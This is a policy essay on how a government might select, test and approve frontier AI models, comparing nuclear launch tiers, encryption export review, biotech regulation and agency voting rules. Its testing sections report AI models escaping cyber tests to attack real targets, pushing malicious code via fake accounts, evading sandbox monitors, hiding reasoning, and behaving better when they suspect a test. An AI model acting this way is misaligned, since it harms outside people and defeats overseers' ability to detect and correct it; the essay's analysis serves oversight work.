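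Assigning review by intended use works well for a product that reads X-rays or screens loan applications, because the health or finance regulator already knows the field. A frontier model has no single intended use at release, and an attacker won't declare how they plan to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can also burden developers indirectly, because compliance costs deter their customers.

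The best way to select models for review is to combine developer size with model capability. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and a rule based on spending could require those firms to notify the government of each new model. A short capability test could then identify the models that need a full review. A compute threshold would cover firms that spend less overall but carry out a very large training run. Intended use could help decide which specialists review a model.

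### Nuclear launches and the use of tiers

Not every model that enters review needs the same scrutiny or the same official's signature. The United States has dealt with that problem for spacecraft that carry radioactive material, either as a source of heat and power or as fuel for a reactor. White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), known as NSPM-20, sorts launches into three tiers. It measures the quantity of material in multiples of the A2 value, a limit from international transport rules that differs for each radioactive substance. It measures exposure in rem, a unit of radiation dose. Five to 25 rem is roughly equivalent to 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?*

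| Tier | What puts a launch in the tier | Who authorises a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Material up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes a member of the public to 5–25 rem; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, who must consider an additional safety review |
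| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of exposure above 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The president; for missions outside defence and intelligence, the White House science office director may authorise the launch or refer it to the president |

NSPM-20 also has safety guidelines that apply across all tiers. The chance of an accident that exposes someone to between 0.025 and 5 rem should not exceed 1 in 100. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for 5 to 25 rem and 1 in 100,000 above 25 rem. A mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem meets the guidelines but still needs authorisation at the highest tier. The tier determines who must take responsibility, and the guidelines indicate how much risk is acceptable. An AI review could likewise refer models with high test scores to a more senior official without implying that they are too dangerous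 to release.

The memorandum also created the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission joins when appropriate. For government launches in tiers II and III, the board examines the sponsor's safety analysis, looks for gaps and reports to the head of the sponsoring agency. It doesn't do its own analysis or authorise the launch. It starts work soon after the mission's conceptual design, so that engineers can fix a gap before it delays the launch. For AI, that would mean bringing in the specialists during training, well before a 30-day window opens.

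Commercial launches are a closer comparison than government missions, because frontier models come from private companies. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in every tier, consults other agencies and can ask the board for a review. The company has one licensing authority however dangerous its cargo is, while the amount of expert scrutiny changes with the tier.

The numbers will be harder to copy. Engineers can estimate how often rockets fail and how far plutonium would spread, but nobody can credibly calculate whether the chance that a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic is 1 in 1,000,000. AI tiers would have to be based on cruder measures, such as whether beginners with the model complete a laboratory task that beginners without it fail.

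### Encryption exports and the single entrance

Encryption export controls provide a precedent for routing models to agencies. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, whose export-control bureau, BIS, now runs the system. Companies can classify many ordinary products themselves. For more sensitive ones, including encryption chips, software toolkits and products with unpublished algorithms, the company sends BIS a classification request that answers technical questions about the product's algorithms, key lengths and key management.

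NSA also gets a copy, so its code-breakers can review the file from the start. BIS remains the company's point of contact and issues the classification. If BIS has not objected 30 days after the request, the company can generally start exporting under a standing exception to the licence requirement. Days when BIS has put the request on hold, for example to get missing information, don't count. Some products still need a licence for sales to foreign governments.

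Under this arrangement, BIS can receive files without having its own cryptographers to judge them, and exporters do not have to guess which agency will care about their product. The Commerce Department could do the same for frontier models. CAISI, already industry's main contact for testing, could accept each file, record the date, and send copies to NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the health agencies the same day. CAISI would need enough cleared staff and secure systems to handle classified replies, but forwarding a file takes far fewer people than testing a model.

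BIS also narrowed its review requirement as strong encryption became common, and in 2010 it stopped requiring the 30-day review for most mass-market products. AI capabilities become common much faster, so a fixed capability threshold would soon send reviewers many models that add little to what anyone can already download. Officials would need to compare each new model with the best ones already publicly available and revise the threshold several times a year.

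### Biotechnology and routing by existing mandate

The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which the White House science office published in 1986, assumes that existing laws are adequate for genetically engineered products. It assigns each product to an agency according to what the product is and how people will use it, rather than sending every product to one agency first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food, drugs and medical products, EPA handles pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles plant pests and animal vaccines. The advantage of this approach is speed, since no one had to create an agency or wait for Congress, and regulators kept the subjects they knew.

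Some products fall under several agencies' mandates, and others under none. Maize that makes its own insecticide concerns USDA as a crop, EPA as a pesticide and FDA as a food. But USDA's authority over engineered plants depended on a possible plant-pest risk, which in practice often came from the use of genetic material from a pest. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass because its developer, Scotts, had used no such material, even though the grass could spread like any other.

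The agency responsible for a product can also change during review. Oxitec engineered a mosquito to reduce wild mosquito populations and took it to FDA, which was treating altered DNA in animals as a veterinary drug. In 2017 FDA transferred responsibility for such mosquitoes to EPA because it considered a product for killing off mosquitoes to be a pesticide. EPA allowed a field trial in 2020.

The AquAdvantage salmon shows how review can drag on when a product goes to a poorly suited agency. AquaBounty gave an Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species so that it would reach market size sooner. The company opened its file with FDA in 1995, but the agency did not publish final guidance on applying its animal-drug powers to engineered animals until 2009. It approved the fish under those powers in November 2015. A labelling dispute then kept the salmon out of the country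 until 2019, and in 2020 a federal judge found that FDA had not adequately examined what would happen if the fish escaped. Determined opponents in Congress and the fishing industry were part of the problem. But a drug regulator was also poorly placed to judge the effects of an escaped fish, and the company had to wait while FDA worked out how its old law applied.

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, recommended simpler routes to market and exemptions for familiar kinds of product. It also recommended a national office in the Executive Office of the President to coordinate the specialist regulators, which would remain in place.

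Routing by mandate would work even less well for frontier models because, unlike engineered crops, they have no known purpose. No agency is clearly responsible for the danger that a model defies its operators, so that danger could go unreviewed, as the bluegrass did. Existing mandates can help decide which agencies should receive copies of a file, but they are a poor guide to which agency should receive the original.

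### Updates to a released model

Developers revise their models constantly, and restarting the review for every revision would overwhelm the testers. Encryption rules require a new classification request when a company changes a product's cryptographic functions, but generally not for patches and upgrades that don't affect those functions. Similarly, under NSPM-20, a space power system can have its own safety report, which sets out the conditions under which its analysis holds. A later mission within those conditions need not repeat the work, and a mission outside them needs extra analysis only for the difference. In a memorandum on space reactors, the White House (2026) asks agencies to look for further savings by accepting one another's safety analyses.

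For a frontier model, those conditions could include its test scores, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the customers who can reach it. Higher scores or looser safeguards would trigger another review, but a change of tone would not. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have used a compute threshold, covering a new version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Claude Sonnet scores suggest that this kind of rule may be unreliable, since later training can add ability without improving the underlying pretraining result. A short repeat of the original tests would be a better check, and developers could run it themselves for minor updates.

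### Models used only inside the company

A review triggered by release doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for itself. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chart of its own progress includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If Anthropic never released the November model, it would not undergo a pre-release review.

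In July 2026, OpenAI had an accident at this stage when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency-services official, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks the state should have kept to SB 1047. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI asked the state on 22 August to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

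An earlier trigger could apply when a company first gives a model to its staff for ordinary work, or lets it act for long periods without supervision. A developer trigger would help because the government would already know which companies to ask. The company should give notice before it uses the model widely. That notice would still not have caught the Hugging Face attack if the model was in testing at the time, so the strongest models would need agreed containment rules before testing starts.

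### Open weights and foreign models

Developers can usually publish encryption source code online without asking BIS, and since 2021 they have had to notify it only if the cryptography is non-standard. This leniency makes sense for mathematics that anyone can look up. Extending it to a frontier model whose weights aren't yet public would give up the government's last chance to act before anyone can copy the weights.

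Publishing a model's weights should trigger a separate review, even if the model has already passed review as a hosted service, because the developer gives up control over its users and safeguards. Testers should examine the model as if someone had already removed its safeguards through further training, because no later trigger will reliably detect when someone does this on a private computer.

Foreign developers can ignore an American trigger for review. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. No American agency had the power to examine it before release.

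In the 12 days between the two dates, American testers could still have used the hosted model like any other customer and warned the owners of vulnerable systems before the weights became public. When a foreign model appears, officials should open a file on it and send the model to the same specialists as a domestic one. They can't delay the release, but they can advise federal agencies and American cloud companies on whether to run the model. They also need the results to judge American models fairly. In June, according to Anthropic, an earlier Kimi model found the same software flaws that had led the government to restrict Fable 5.

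## Who tests the model

Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and, for some dangers, classified information. A government could assign all the testing to one evaluator, have a different agency test for each danger, or have a central civilian evaluator call on specialists. The choice affects how many agencies handle an unreleased model, who can read the test questions, and whether anyone sees all the results together.

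### From delivery to report

With a single evaluator, the developer delivers the model once, usually as both the version it plans to sell and one with reduced safeguards. The testers can use the model on the company's servers, or the company can install a copy in a government building. Keeping it on the company's servers protects the weights, but the company may be able to read the testers' questions. Classified questions therefore require a government site or servers approved for secret work. The testers also need security clearances, and the Energy Department has its own clearance system for nuclear weapons data. One team then writes one report, and the decision-maker and the developer know whom to ask about it.

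A single evaluator is also more likely to follow up a problem that crosses fields. During a hacking test in July 2026, British testers found that a model had acted against real people outside the exercise. Researchers at the same institute who study disobedient models could investigate why. An agency that tested only for hacking might only have fixed its network. But a single evaluator would have to build knowledge of bombs, pathogens and codes that other agencies already have from their main work.

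If each agency tests for the danger in its own field, the secret test questions stay with the people who wrote them. NSA would test the model's hacking ability in its own buildings with its own cleared staff, and the weapons laboratories and health agencies would do the same in their fields. The developer would have to deliver the reduced-safeguard version several times, and each extra copy or connection could leak. It would also have to agree the June order's confidentiality terms with each agency separately. The agencies' reports would be hard to combine. NSA might grade hacking on a classified scale while a health agency described how far beginners got with a laboratory task, and the decision-maker would have to weigh one against the other. Nobody would test for a danger that no agency is responsible for, such as a model acting against its operators' instructions.

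A central civilian evaluator can keep most of the advantages of both. The developer gives the model to the evaluator, which runs the unclassified tests. For classified tests, a specialist either brings the questions to the evaluator's secure room or uses the model from the specialist's own building, then gives the evaluator a graded result but not the questions. The evaluator then writes a full classified report for the decision-maker and a shorter one to help the developer fix the model. The TRAINS taskforce already gives CAISI a way to call on the other agencies. The design fails if the specialists are too busy to help, or if the evaluator has too little standing to make them answer on time.

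Private companies can supply some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and the company wrote 600 questions whose answers could have legitimate or dangerous uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

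Other tests have to come from inside government. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of a test for whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. An outside company can't write that test without access to that information.

### CAISI or NSA

In 2026 American officials argued over whether CAISI, the civilian office, or the intelligence agencies should be at the centre of testing. CAISI's May announcement of new testing agreements disappeared from its website within days. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reports that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that nobody told CAISI's staff why. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies,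 which would have prevented it from coordinating tests.

A draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, and the version he signed on 2 June gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a right to be consulted.

Supporters of the intelligence agencies argued that a model that could break into computer systems by itself was a national security matter, and that a standards office shouldn't be the first to examine it. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Others in the administration wanted to run the tests through the NSA, which was already working with CAISI.

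Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models to intelligence agencies, and that other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon. Gold also reports the view that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Much of the industry preferred CAISI because it already had agreements and technical staff.

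NSA is better placed to write and run the hacking tests because it knows what foreign attackers can do. That expertise doesn't justify making it the main evaluator, since it has little to offer on biology or on models that disobey. It is harder to judge whether testing by NSA would discourage companies from volunteering their models. Anthropic let NSA test Mythos in April during a legal fight with NSA's parent department, so at least one company was willing. But a developer that sells to European governments may hesitate to be seen giving an American spy agency a version of its model with the safeguards off.

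NSA was in a stronger position by the end of the summer. In late August, a few weeks after officials finished the voluntary framework, NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Taken literally, "all" goes well beyond the order, which provides for access only to models that reach the cyber threshold.

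### CAISI's money and influence

CAISI has a yearly budget of $10 million and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer. Published figures for its budget differ because of the loan. With roughly 30 staff, the office would struggle to fully review several companies' models in the same week.

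CAISI's staff have a strong reputation. In the summer they included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But Transformer reports that their work seems to have had little effect on the June decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and the office seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic switched both off. The decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that assessing the risk was CAISI's job. If CAISI did the assessment, officials have never disclosed what it found.

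CAISI was more visible afterward, when it tested GPT-5.6 and, according to Anthropic, the new safeguards on Fable 5. Those tests may have made officials more comfortable letting the models return. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were already pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, so it is hard to tell how much difference the tests made.

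The office's position had not clearly improved by December. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November, ABC News cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Some people hope this will bring the office more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Closer ties to the White House could give CAISI's results more weight, but there is still no public case of a CAISI finding stopping a release or changing its terms.

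In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because it has weapons laboratories and supercomputers. However, a move would take time and would not give CAISI the power to make a company hand over a model, which would require a new law.

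### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a working example of a central civilian evaluator. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. American comparisons put its budget at about $80–90 million a year, and it has more than three times CAISI's staff. Like CAISI, it has no direct power to regulate.

In Britain, AISI, a civilian institute, does the testing with specialist help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The June order instead puts GCHQ's American equivalent in charge of the determination, in consultation with civilians. AISI also has influence through personal links. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in 2025.

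OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. This is a sign that AISI is productive, but the comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have reported classified findings that a company could not publish. By late 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

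AISI's worst failure in 2026 was in securing its own tests. In July it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

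AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that spreads testing over five agencies would need safe facilities at all five, and even AISI, with its money and expertise, got this wrong. That favours running the most dangerous tests at one or two well-guarded sites, whichever agency writes the questions.

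### Checking the evaluator

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June order, NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The objection is partly right. Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark, and agencies commonly apply standards they set, as the highway safety agency does with cars. But that agency publishes its crash data, so a carmaker or a university can check its work. Because the NSA benchmark is classified, a badly chosen threshold could miss dangerous models for months, or catch harmless ones, without anyone outside noticing.

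Developers may be unable to point out mistakes in the assessments, since officials don't have to show them the assessments. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that a company can't opt out of assessment, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that the order provides no way to settle a disagreement between government testers and a developer over how serious a flaw is.

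The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations outside the civil service that work mainly for the government under long contracts. The proposed candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them.

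This would make the assessment more independent of developers than of NSA. The Defense Department, which contains NSA, would appoint the centres, and they already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. A centre that depends on Defense contracts may be reluctant to tell NSA that its threshold is wrong. It would help if the centre sent its report to NSA, CAISI and the White House at the same time, so that NSA could not quietly set it aside. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and could do the same job for nuclear and biological tests.

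Adding an assessor also takes time, as the Federation acknowledges, and the government has the model for at most 30 days. The centre could save time by checking the benchmark once or twice a year and retesting only a sample of models, or only those close to the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a body to accredit and fund independent testers. It argues that safety claims now rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because CAISI and AISI also test models, but both depend on companies agreeing to give them access.

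### When a model suspects a test

If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, a decision-maker can be confident that it has the ability. A failure is less informative, because the testers may have had too little time or poor tools, or the model may have held back. Tests of obedience provide even weaker evidence if the model can tell that the situation is staged.

In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which studies how easily a monitor, typically another AI system that reads a model's actions and written reasoning, can catch misbehaviour. According to the paper, many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of them is the need to reason in writing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working,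 mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. Testers who rely on the written reasoning to learn why a model acted as it did will therefore have less evidence.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A decision-maker who saw only the 45% would overestimate how often the model escapes, but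 the refusal rate alone would not show how capable it is when it tries.

In 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can do this without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect on behavior. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

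A small experiment shows how testers could measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that told the model this was a test of how AI agents behave cut cheating to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one situation, and peralice calls the result tentative. Government testers could run the same comparison on a larger scale and report the difference.

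Testers can also disagree about why newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI re-examined the July incident, but the two organizations disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Only better training would be a reason to relax restrictions on the newer models.

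Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour, even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated repeats of the July test, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

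A useful test report would show the decision-maker which version of the model the testers used, how long they had, how often the model refused, and how much its behaviour changed when it was told about the test. Even then, finding no problems with obedience should not be the main reason to allow a release. Limits on the tools the model can use, a small first group of customers and a tested way to withdraw the model would still help if that finding turned out to be wrong.

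## How the voting rule changes the mistakes a review makes

Agencies that read the same test report may disagree about whether the developer should release the model. The NSA might consider the model's hacking ability too dangerous, while Commerce finds the risk acceptable. The government then needs a rule for combining their opinions into one decision.

Reviewers can mistakenly block a safe model, which keeps a useful product from its customers, or approve a dangerous one. A voting rule that makes blocking easier prevents more dangerous releases but also blocks more safe models.

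### Three agencies, three rules

Suppose three agencies examine each model independently, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and misses 20% of dangerous ones. These numbers are illustrative. Real error rates would be hard to measure because nobody can be sure which blocked models would have done harm.

If any one agency can block a release, a safe model gets through only when all three approve it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the agencies block 27.1% of safe models. The chance that all three miss a dangerous model and let it through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In the table, *a* is the chance that an agency wrongly objects to a safe model, and *m* is the chance that it misses a dangerous one.

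| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agency can block | 1 − (1 − a)³ = 27.1% | m³ = 0.8% |
| Two of the three can block | 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 2.8% | 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 10.4% |
| All three must agree to block | a³ = 0.1% | 1 − (1 − m)³ = 48.8% |

The general formulas cover *n* agencies and a rule that blocks a release when at least *b* of them object:

Safe models stopped = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from j = b to j = n

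Dangerous models released = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from j = 0 to j = b − 1

Here *j* is the number of agencies that object, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* agencies out of *n*.

A majority vote of three agencies makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one agency working alone, which would stop 10% of safe models and release 20% of dangerous ones. If every agency has a veto, more safe models are stopped as the group grows. Ten agencies, about as many as take part in the TRAINS taskforce, would stop 65.1% of safe models.

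*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same trade-off in organisations that choose which projects to pursue. In its hierarchy, a project moves up a level only if the level below approves it, so any level can stop it. In its polyarchy, one unit's approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another. An AI review that worked like a polyarchy would let a developer that NSA had refused try Commerce instead. In the example, developers would eventually get approval for 48.8% of dangerous models.

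Two years later, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and showed that the best voting rule depends on how common bad projects are, how much damage one does, and how much a good one is worth. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous. Replacing majority rule with a veto for each agency would stop about 23 more safe models and about 0.5 more dangerous ones per 100 models reviewed. By their formula, the veto is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 48 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the ratio rises to about 250.

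Whether a veto passes that test depends on how long it blocks a release. Officials kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for 13 days. A delay of that length probably does far less than a 48th of the harm of a successful attack on a power grid, so a veto that only leads to a short pause and more testing is fairly easy to justify. An indefinite ban does much more harm, and it prevents little if attackers can already get the same help from other models.

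Better tests would make a veto less necessary. Sah and Stiglitz show that when the two kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as individual judgement improves.

### When agencies make the same mistakes

The 0.8% figure depends on the agencies making their mistakes independently. If all three rely on one test and read it the same way, they make the same mistakes, so under every voting rule they stop 10% of safe models and release 20% of dangerous ones, just as one agency would. If they share a single test result in half of their reviews and work independently in the rest, they release 10.4% of dangerous models even when each agency has a veto, which is 13 times the 0.8% figure.

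A drawback of having a central evaluator is that if NSA, the Energy Department and CISA all vote on CAISI's report, their three votes may amount to one opinion. The problem is smaller if specialists write and grade their own tests while CAISI provides access to the model. Separate tests still wouldn't help much against a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because it could do so in every agency's tests.

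Agencies also differ in which dangers they can detect. Suppose a model is dangerous only because of the biological information it can provide, and only one of the three agencies has the expertise to notice. That agency still misses 20% of such models. The other two can't detect the danger, so each objects 10% of the time, as often as it would to a safe model.

Under a majority rule, the biology agency can block a model only if at least one other agency objects too. It objects to 80% of dangerous models, and in 19% of those cases at least one of the others also happens to object, which blocks 15.2% of dangerous models. In another 0.2% of cases, the biology agency misses the danger but both of the others object by mistake. The majority rule therefore lets through the remaining 84.6%. If any agency can block a model, a dangerous one gets through only when the biology agency misses the danger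 and neither of the others objects, which happens 16.2% of the time.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share the same goals and tell one another only whether they approve. Real agencies can also explain their reasons. If the biology agency always persuaded the other two, a majority would release only 20% of these models. But persuasion may fail if the evidence is too secret to share or the other agencies are under pressure to approve the model. A formal veto keeps the specialist's finding from being outvoted in those cases.

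### A veto limited to each agency's field

The biology example is a reason to let each agency block a release only for a danger in its own field. The NSA could then block a model for its hacking ability but not for its effect on bank lending.

Limiting each agency to objections within its own field reduces mistakes only if agencies would otherwise object to things they don't understand. Suppose that half of each agency's wrong objections concern matters outside its field. Removing them cuts the share of safe models stopped from 27.1% to 14.3%. The share of biologically dangerous models released rises only from 16.2% to about 18%, because the other agencies' wrong objections had stopped few of these models by luck. If agencies already keep to their own fields, the limit has no effect, but the government could still reduce false alarms by asking only the agencies whose fields a short first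 test had flagged.

Even a limited veto can make officials too cautious. The public will blame an official who approves a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost when an official blocks a safe one. If holding a veto made each of the three agencies object to 20% of safe models instead of 10%, together they would stop 48.8% of them.

A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. An agency might withhold consent until another department gives it a larger role in testing, or until the company offers something unrelated to the danger. Anthropic made its June commitments to the government while its models were under restriction. Each extra veto holder may also delay the decision by answering slowly.

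A strict system of field vetoes would also leave some dangers outside every agency's field. For example, nobody could block a release because the model might defy its operators, unless the government assigned that danger to someone, perhaps CAISI.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. Tsebelis was comparing national political systems, but the reasoning also applies to agencies.

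For a frontier model, the effect of requiring more agencies to agree depends on the status quo. It makes release harder if the company needs permission, but it makes a dangerous model harder to stop if the company may release unless officials intervene. Lifting the restriction on Fable 5 reportedly required approval from more agencies than imposing it had.

The same logic applies to the rules of the review. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, veto player theory predicts that governments with more veto players will keep to their policies better but adapt them less easily. Difficulty adapting is a serious weakness when officials may need to revise a capability threshold several times a year. It would be better to let one agency update the threshold after consulting the others, even if several agencies can block a release.

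Putting every power in one agency would avoid vetoes between agencies, but it is rarely a lasting solution. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that lawmakers often give agencies overlapping duties and that merging the agencies does not solve the resulting problems. Reviewing the article on the law website Jotwell, one reader notes that fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety. In a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) calls the choice between combining and dividing decisions a permanent problem of government.

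Freeman and Rossi recommend coordination tools that include requirements that agencies interact, formal agreements between agencies, and joint policymaking. In an AI review, an agency could have a veto in its own field and a right to comment on everything else. The lead agency could still reject good advice, but it would have to answer the comments in writing, which would leave a record that it had been warned.

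### The Invention Secrecy Act

The United States has long given single agencies a veto over the publication of inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, Patent Office staff screen each new application for subjects that might affect national security and refer possible cases to defence agencies. The current list of subjects is secret, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The 1971 list, now public, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

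Under U.S. patent law, one agency's objection is enough to keep an invention secret. If the head of a defence agency believes that publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents "shall order" secrecy, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Other agencies don't vote, and the commissioner can't refuse. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, says the Patent Office "waits table" for the agencies. The inventor must keep the invention secret and can't receive a patent while the order lasts. If the agency shows that even examining the application might endanger the national interest, the commissioner must also keep the file sealed.

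At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures. The government imposed 356 orders that year and lifted 40, equal to about 0.6% of the year-end total. From fiscal 2020 to 2024 it imposed 674 and lifted 81, none of them in fiscal 2021.

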